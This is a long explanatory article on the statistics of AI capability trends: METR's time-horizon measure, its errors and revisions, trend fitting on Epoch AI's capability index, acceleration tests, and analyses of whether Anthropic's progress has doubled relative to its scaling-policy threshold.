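*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The idea of tying ability to an outside scale is older than AI benchmarks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares the measure with the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading ability.

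### Timing people

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, automatically scored problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of shorter tasks METR wrote for the purpose. METR pays professionals to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools the AI models get. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals average about five years of relevant experience.

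The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. One very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it would raise the ordinary mean. If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary mean is 3.7 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had too few valid human attempts at 29% of the tasks and instead used an expert's estimate of how long people would take. Estimates are most common among the long tasks. By January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them.

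### Fitting the curve

Each AI model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. METR then fits a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model. The tasks belong to about 80 families of related problems. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

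The table shows the curve for an AI model with a two-hour horizon and a slope β of 0.6, which is roughly the slope that METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 78% |
| 1 hour | 60% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 40% |
| 16 hours | 22% |

Because the curve is so shallow, small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. An increase of 5 percentage points near 50% is 0.2 logits, and dividing by the slope gives an increase of 0.33 in ln h, or 40% in the horizon.

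METR calculates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each new sample. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the current suite, the estimate is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

The intervals are wide because the number of tasks is limited, and more attempts at the same tasks would barely narrow them. For tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, two attempts at the same task have a correlation of about 2/3. With that correlation, the formula for correlated benchmarks implies that eight attempts at one task give about as much information as 1.4 attempts at different tasks. Across the whole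 dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that every attempt had the same result in 83% of the sets of attempts, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI model works for two hours. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model can do half of what a professional does in two hours. The professionals METR timed were new to every task, and people who know a project can do more in the same time. Real work also has less clear goals than METR's tasks, and METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

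The scale assumes that tasks that take humans longer are generally harder for AI models. This holds fairly well for METR's software tasks. But METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

Even where the assumption holds, the horizon depends on the tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR's curve to AI models' results on an online collection of mathematical programming puzzles. A rival curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time, gave nearly the same ranking of the models, with horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of this one benchmark because they depend on its puzzles and on which people's solving times are used as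 the human baseline.

### From 170 tasks to 228

The version that METR released in March 2025 had 170 tasks. Frontier models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was just under an hour. But the tasks that determined the result mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes, so the suite was nearing the limit of the horizons it could measure.

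In January 2026 METR replaced it with version 1.1. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST, and the tasks METR removed or revised were generally confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| AI model | Horizon in the first version (minutes) | Horizon in version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
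|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Every new estimate except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is inside its old interval, but the trend is steeper because the estimates for older AI models went down and those for newer ones went up. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold in the first version of the estimates and 61-fold in version 1.1. Based on those two AI models alone, the doubling time would fall from about 188 days to 148. In METR's own fit to the AI models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused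 its old estimates for the three earliest AI models.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this explains little of the difference. With the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes on the old software and 119 on the new. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

The interval for each AI model is supposed to cover this kind of change, and it did for six of the seven models. But this is a weak test because METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found that the two public datasets also share 1,707 runs and concluded that they are not independent replications. An entirely new set of tasks could have changed the estimates more.

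### The November 2026 update

Version 1.1 soon had too few long tasks as well. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task was longer than 30 hours, so METR had to estimate the 50% point for the strongest AI models with little data from longer tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported METR's results on new, harder tasks. Public AI models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported. On the old suite, version 1.1 had given doubling times of 4.3 months for AI models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024, so the new figure falls between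 the two.

METR also tested AI models on work that is hard to score automatically. It had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The 27-hour figure therefore applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

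### How much the analysis matters

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The software had penalized large values of the slope β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong AI model's horizon, so the curve has to be extended to reach 50%, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, if an AI model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 10.1 hours with a slope of 0.60 and 12.4 hours with a slope of 0.55. The correction lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

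METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then examined what else could change the estimates. The table shows the effects on the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models at the time.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks with public solutions | Usually 5–10% either way, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
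| Random error in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% plausible |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |

The shape of the curve matters because AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve assigns such failures a very low probability unless its slope is shallow, so a few of them flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. Kwa's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) describes the same problem for very hard tasks, where better performance can lower an AI model's 80% horizon.

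METR also fitted about ten other statistical models, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and smoothed averages with no fixed shape. Their 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. METR tested the fits by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted these results best, evidently because estimating a separate slope for each AI model adds more noise than information.

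A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon a lot. Removing the 34 tasks whose solutions are public lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the suite. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how noisy a horizon is when it depends on so few long tasks.

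METR concludes that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the published intervals and that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. That is true of each alternative on its own. But nearly all of them lower the horizons of the strongest AI models, so their effects could add up, whereas random errors would tend to cancel. Adding up the rows of the table would overstate the total, though, because the effects overlap. For example, error in the human times is one reason the fitted curves are shallow.

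The trend is less sensitive than the individual horizons. Going from GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon to a 12-hour horizon takes 7.7 doublings. Lowering the 12-hour horizon by 40% removes 0.7 of a doubling, which makes the average doubling time about 11% longer.

### Errors in the human times

METR's bootstrap treats each task's human time as exact. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

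Random errors of this size make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to be at the top of the list if its error was upward. Suppose the true lengths of a set of tasks center on one hour, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural logs, and the expert estimates have the error that METR found, a standard deviation of 1.05. If an expert estimates a task at 16 hours, the best guess of its true length is only 6.4 hours:

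ln(true length) ≈ ln(16) × 1.5²/(1.5² + 1.05²) = 1.86

To estimate the effect on horizons with a method called SIMEX, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave the 30% reduction in the table. The range of this estimate is wide because METR had no data with less error than the original times.

A systematic error, by contrast, affects all human times in the same direction. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the points on METR's chart all move up by the same distance, so the doubling time stays the same.

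*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, more than the gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

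METR counts only successful attempts, which probably makes its estimates of human working time too low. If three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2.9 hours. If a fourth gave up after 8 hours, counting that as an 8-hour attempt raises the mean to 3.7 hours, which is probably still too low. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR points out that the professionals it times lack the context people have in their own jobs, so they probably take longer than an expert would at work, which would make the estimates too high.

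An error in the human times that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional. If the human times are right at 4 minutes but half of what they should be at 8 hours, those points are really 7.9 doublings apart instead of 6.9, and a measured doubling time of 131 days should be about 114 days. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

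### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f that can bend but never fall:

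ln(p/(1−p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, and all AI models share the same f and β. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around the value that f predicts. Tasks in the same family have related difficulties, and repeated attempts at one task have correlated results.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models, however long they take people. A tenfold rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

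Nguyen and Fithian compared the fits by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. Both of their versions had better average scores than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures of accuracy. The straight line did better than METR's published method on all but one measure. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including several from the GPT-4 period. For some of these, the new horizon is outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest AI models, the three fits are nearly the same.

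Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled the abilities, α, to fit METR's chart. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. An AI model's ability depends on its results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range affects it little. METR's chart is therefore a good record of general ability on these tasks, but its labels in minutes are less reliable for the AI models in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Neither they nor METR used release dates in the fit, so the growth comes entirely from the data.

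Nobody knows whether the line stays straight for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new tasks longer than the 30 hours the old suite covered should follow the same relationship. If the curve were flat between one week and one month, for example, horizons could jump from one to the other after a small gain in ability.

### Converting capability into hours

Timing people is expensive, and most benchmarks have no human times. BRIDGE, a method published in February 2026, uses IRT to estimate them. An analyst first estimates each task's difficulty from AI models' successes and failures, then uses the timed tasks to find how difficulty relates to the logarithm of human time. That relationship gives an estimated human time for each untimed task. For example, if timed tasks of difficulty 1 take people about an hour and those of difficulty 2 take about four hours, an untimed task of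 difficulty 1.5 gets an estimate of two hours.

BRIDGE needs AI models that have attempted both timed and untimed tasks, since their results put the two sets on one scale. It works poorly where the curve of difficulty against human time is flat, because an untimed task as hard as those in Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch could take people anything from 2 to 30 minutes. The estimated times also reflect what AI models find hard. An ARC-AGI puzzle that most people solve easily would get a long estimated time if most AI models failed it. BRIDGE can therefore extend METR's scale to benchmarks that resemble METR's tasks, but checking whether human time predicts difficulty on a new kind of benchmark still requires timing people.

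Ho and colleagues convert the overall capability of each AI model into a time horizon, instead of converting tasks. They fitted a straight line between the capabilities on their scale and the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.85, which leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. The seven version 1.1 horizons listed earlier have a standard deviation of 2.7 doublings. If the AI models used to fit the line were about as spread out, its typical error is √0.15 × 2.7, or about one doubling. A converted horizon of 4 hours could then easily be 2 or 8 hours, and the 95% range would run from about 1 to 16 hours. For AI models released within a few months of each other, this error could be larger than the differences between their horizons.

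A similar calculation works for the current ECI. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150, and their horizons in version 1.1 are 3.5 and 214 minutes, so the horizon doubles about every 4 ECI points. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 would correspond to a horizon of about 55 hours, twice the longest that Kinniment and colleagues reported for a public AI model. A line through two points is crude, and METR's newer tasks may be harder for their length than the older ones. Either problem would be enough to produce a gap of this size.

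Converted horizons are also much longer than the ones developers measure on their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80% success, horizons converted from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Conversion error is closer to a factor of 2, so it can explain little of that gap. Most of the gap probably arises because converted horizons estimate how an AI model would do on METR's well-specified tasks, while work inside a company is messier.

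## Fitting a trend to the combined scores

To draw a trend in AI capability, an analyst plots each model's capability estimate against its release date and fits a line. The slope depends on the scores, which models are included, when the series starts and which errors the fit allows for.

### Which AI models to plot

Most analysts plot a frontier series, which contains only the AI models that set a new record on release. Otherwise, the many small, cheap models that developers sell alongside their best ones would pull the line down. Epoch AI tried the frontier series and three alternatives in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

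| Series | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | AI models that beat every earlier release | Favors lucky scores |
| Named releases | Main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | Depends on how companies name their products |
| Daily best | The highest score so far, for every day | Rises when releases become more frequent |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line between one record and the next, read off for every day | Credits progress before anyone released it |

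The daily best can rise faster simply because new records come more often. Suppose the capability developers could release grows steadily by 14 ECI points a year. If a new record comes every six months, the daily best climbs in steps of 7 points and trails the steady line by 3.5 points on average. With monthly records, it trails by only 0.6. Moving from six-monthly to monthly records would therefore add about 3 points, or two and a half months of apparent progress, even though the underlying rate stayed the same.

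The frontier series favors lucky scores because an overestimated AI model is more likely to set a record than an underestimated one. A lucky score also raises the record that later models must beat, so a slightly better successor may be left out of the series. In Epoch AI's table of record-setters, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from OpenAI's o1 in March 2025 with an ECI of 144.6 against 142.7. If the errors are independent, the widths of the two models' 90% intervals imply about a 12% chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not the more capable model.

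If each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 ECI points, the best-of-many formula gives an average upward bias of 0.8 points in the winner's score among two equally capable models, and 1.7 points among five. A constant bias raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. But if the number of serious contenders grew from two to five over two years, the growing bias would make the slope about 0.45 points a year too steep. That is 3% of the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the frontier since September 2024, so luck is a minor problem for a long frontier trend. It is a bigger problem for a short trend, where a single point near either end can tilt the line.

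### Where the series starts

The slope of a trend through Epoch AI's record-setting models also depends heavily on the first point. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, has an ECI of 136.6, and o3, released in April 2025, has 147.1. A line from o1-mini to o3 rises 17.6 points a year. A line from o1, released in December 2024, to o3 rises 13.4 points a year, about a quarter less. If o1-mini's true value were at the bottom of its 90% interval, the line from o1-mini would rise 23.8 points a year.

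Analysts often start a series at a landmark release, which makes this worse, because an AI model usually becomes a landmark by being well ahead of earlier models. *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's early hint of a 2024 speed-up in time horizons was based on only six AI models.

A trend fitted to a longer series is less sensitive to the first point, but the series is more likely to span a change in the growth rate. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On their scale, 0.55 units is about the increase from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When they allowed the line to bend, it rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. If the bend is real, 0.55 is an average of two rates and doesn't match the growth in either period.

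### Errors that more AI models do not shrink

An AI model's estimate can miss the trend line because the AI model really is ahead of its time or behind it, or because its own scores are off. Ordinary regression treats both as independent scatter. For n AI models spread evenly over T years, with a scatter of s around the line, the standard error of the slope is about

s√12 / (T√n)

If scores scatter around the trend by 2 ECI points, the slope of a trend fitted to 12 AI models over three years has a standard error of 0.67 points a year. With 48 models over the same period, the standard error is 0.33.

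Other errors affect many AI models together. Newer AI models take newer benchmarks, and if the scale overstates or understates how much harder those are, the estimates for all the newer AI models shift up or down together. The same error δ in every estimate from the second half of the series changes the fitted slope by 1.5δ/T. If δ has a standard deviation of 2 points, that adds a standard error of 1 point a year over three years, however many AI models the analyst plots. The total standard error is 1.2 points a year with 12 AI models and still 1.05 with 48.

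The ECI's anchors also produce a shared error, because any error in the measured distance between the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, stretches or shrinks the entire scale. If each anchor's estimate has a standard error of 1 point, as in the earlier example, the 20-point distance is uncertain by 1.4 points, or 7%. Every slope in ECI points is then also uncertain by 7%, which is 1 point a year for a slope of 14 points a year. This error cancels in the ratio of two slopes, because it multiplies both by the same factor.

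An error that is the same for every AI model, such as a harness that lowers each model's score by 2 points, changes only the height of the trend line.

### Refitting the trend on every draw

A trend fitted to published point estimates treats them as exact. The remedy is to use the 4,000 draws behind the ECI, which include the shared errors. A draw in which the newest benchmarks are harder than expected, for example, raises all the AI models that took them. The analyst fits the trend separately in each draw, which gives 4,000 slopes, and then adds two sources of variance:

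variance of the slope = average of the squared standard errors within draws + variance of the slopes between draws

The resulting uncertainty range is somewhat too wide, because each draw adds noise to estimates that already contain some. The alternative is to include the trend line in the statistical model that estimates the capabilities. That gives the right width if the trend has the assumed shape, but it also pulls the capability estimates toward that shape, which the ECI deliberately avoids.

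With flat priors like Epoch AI's, picking the record-setters afresh in every draw worsens the bias toward lucky scores, even though it reflects uncertainty about which AI models really set records. If two equally capable AI models each have a standard error of s, the higher of their published estimates is 0.56s too high on average. The higher of their values in a draw is 0.80s too high on average, because the draw adds its own noise to the noise in the estimates. It is safer to fix the list of AI models first, or to use named releases, and to test changes to the list separately.

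An analyst can use the same draws to study acceleration, by calculating the ratio of the late slope to the early slope in each draw and counting how often it exceeds 2. This does not require assuming that the ratio follows a bell curve.

### Testing for a bend

Ho and colleagues looked for accelerations by fitting two joined lines to the frontier series, letting the fit choose the date of the join. They counted a bend as an acceleration if the later slope was more than twice the earlier one. On the real data, the fit put the join in April 2024, and the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below their threshold.

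On simulated data, the test detected a twofold speedup in every AI model within two to three months when noise was moderate. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the test reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. Even if the test detected every real acceleration, a positive result would raise a prior probability of 50% only to 72%, and one of 20% to 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to flag periods for further investigation.

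Searching for the date is one reason for the false alarms. A straight trend with random scatter will look bent somewhere, and a program that tries every date will find that place. An analyst can allow for this by simulating many straight trends with the same release dates and scatter, running the full search on each, and checking how often chance produces a ratio as large as the one found in the real data.

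Other evidence supports a bend in 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Training on mathematics and programming tasks raises both measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most thorough published comparison of trend shapes. It tested which curve would have best predicted later AI models' results on each of four measures of capability.

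The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon (version 1.1), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning code. Epoch AI extended the ECI back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5. For the mathematics and WeirdML indices, it fitted item response theory models to individual questions, and it scaled the mathematics index to the ECI's anchors of 130 and 150.

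| Curve | Equation | Growth it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning AI models and one for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
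| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct) | Acceleration that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at the date t₀ |

Here t is the number of years since the first AI model in the series, and the other letters are parameters estimated by the fit. METR's horizons were already on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and the exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

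Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early cutoff, such as June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far the predictions were from the scores of later AI models. Then it added one more data point to the fit and repeated the process until the data ran out. Each fit used only earlier data, as a real forecast would, so a flexible curve that follows the past closely but predicts badly would have large errors. Epoch AI measured errors for the next release and for 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, and chose six months ahead as the main test.

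Epoch AI also tested how easily the winning curve could change by rerunning the comparison with one observation dropped at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for the daily series. It kept on its list any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these reruns. It describes this as a rough guide, not a formal test.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single line through the data since 2023. The reasoning split did best across these three measures. Reasoning AI models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The results were similar for all four ways of choosing the data points.

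The tie between several curves is unsurprising. A straight line that rises 14 points a year and a quadratic that starts at 10 points a year and speeds up can meet at the start and end of a two-year period and differ by only 2 points in the middle. That gap is about the size of the error in a single AI model's ECI.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML index best, with no sign of acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives an AI model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test would probably not have detected a moderate change.

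The study has two weaknesses that bias it toward finding acceleration. Epoch AI fitted the curves by unweighted least squares, which treats every capability estimate as exact. The reasoning split also relies on hindsight, since nobody would have sorted AI models into these two groups before September 2024. Epoch AI notes that the grouping is blurred, because developers started using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) within the same few months. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

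### Anthropic's index and METR's estimate

The same choices affected a much-discussed claim about Anthropic, which maintains its own version of the ECI, usually abbreviated AECI. The AECI covers only Anthropic's models and combines internal benchmarks with public ones, so its values are not comparable with the public ECI. Anthropic published trends with the break placed at different releases. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast.

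A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time employees then studied the company's internal data, including the benchmark scores of unreleased AI models, for eleven weeks ending in late October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

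When METR included AI models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As possible explanations, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the baseline too slow, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

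METR judges from the index and other evidence that Anthropic's AI models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but several have drawn different trend lines through the published chart.

How to interpret the trend depends on whether the strong Mythos AI models of 2026 were a one-off jump or part of a steeper line. By the formula for shared errors, a jump of 9 points halfway through a year raises the slope fitted to that year by 13.5 points. A developer with an underlying rate of 15.5 points a year would then appear to improve by 29 points a year, almost exactly the rate that Anthropic reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that the public AI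 models alone are consistent with a one-off jump, but that the unreleased ones in METR's data rule it out. He notes that including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with both in *dprkay's Shortform*, which reduced the increase in slope to a factor of 1.63, or 1.69 if the new slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. Without the Mythos models, the recent line for Anthropic's Opus series was even steeper, at 34.8 points a year. The Opus line can't stay that steep for long unless the Mythos line also steepens, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos.

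| Analysis of Anthropic's progress | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, break at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| METR, Anthropic's public and internal AI models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump and new slope at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump and delayed new slope | 1.69 |

### A threshold at twofold

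The difference between 1.6 and 2 matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a doubled rate of progress as a safety threshold. The policy contains recommendations that take effect when AI dramatically accelerates AI research. One way to meet this condition is for the company to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in aggregate capabilities, defined as two years of baseline progress in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

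METR's interval doesn't determine whether Anthropic has crossed the line. If the median is 1.9 and the distribution is roughly bell-shaped in logarithms on either side, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. A straight-line fit with a single break therefore gives close to even odds of a ratio above 2, while dprkay's version with a jump gives a ratio clearly below 2.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of curve. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest progress the company saw over at least three generations of AI models, before AI contributed significantly to its research. METR's ratio instead uses the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which was 15.5 points a year. If the fastest rate was 18, a current rate of 28.8 would be only 1.6 times as fast. For the ratio to reach 2, the baseline would have to be 14.4 or lower.

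People have reached different verdicts from the same figures. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In August the company had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

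In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's AI models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. When the number is this uncertain, a company would give a clearer account by reporting the probability of having crossed the threshold, along with its baseline and the shape of its trend, than by answering yes or no.

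The policy doesn't require that AI's own contribution reach a doubling. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone.

### One acceleration per developer

In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The frontier's 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's trend showed no such change until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic started later.

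The example below illustrates this with invented rates, in ECI points a year. In it, developer B overtakes developer A in late 2026.

| Period | Developer A | Developer B | Industry frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2024 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Mid-2024 to late 2025 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Late 2025 to late 2026 | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| After late 2026 | 14 | 20 | 20 |

Each developer doubles its rate once, but the industry frontier speeds up twice, by a factor of 2 and then by 1.4. Someone looking only at the frontier might conclude that progress was compounding. The example also shows why an estimate for all developers can be lower than one for Anthropic alone, as METR found, even if neither of METR's explanations is true.

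The strongest point in nostalgebraist's favor is that nobody attributed the 2024 acceleration to AI systems helping with research, since the agents of that time were too weak, so a similar change at another company a year later may not need that explanation either. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the late 2025 acceleration. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher from METR's report who favored a non-AI explanation, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

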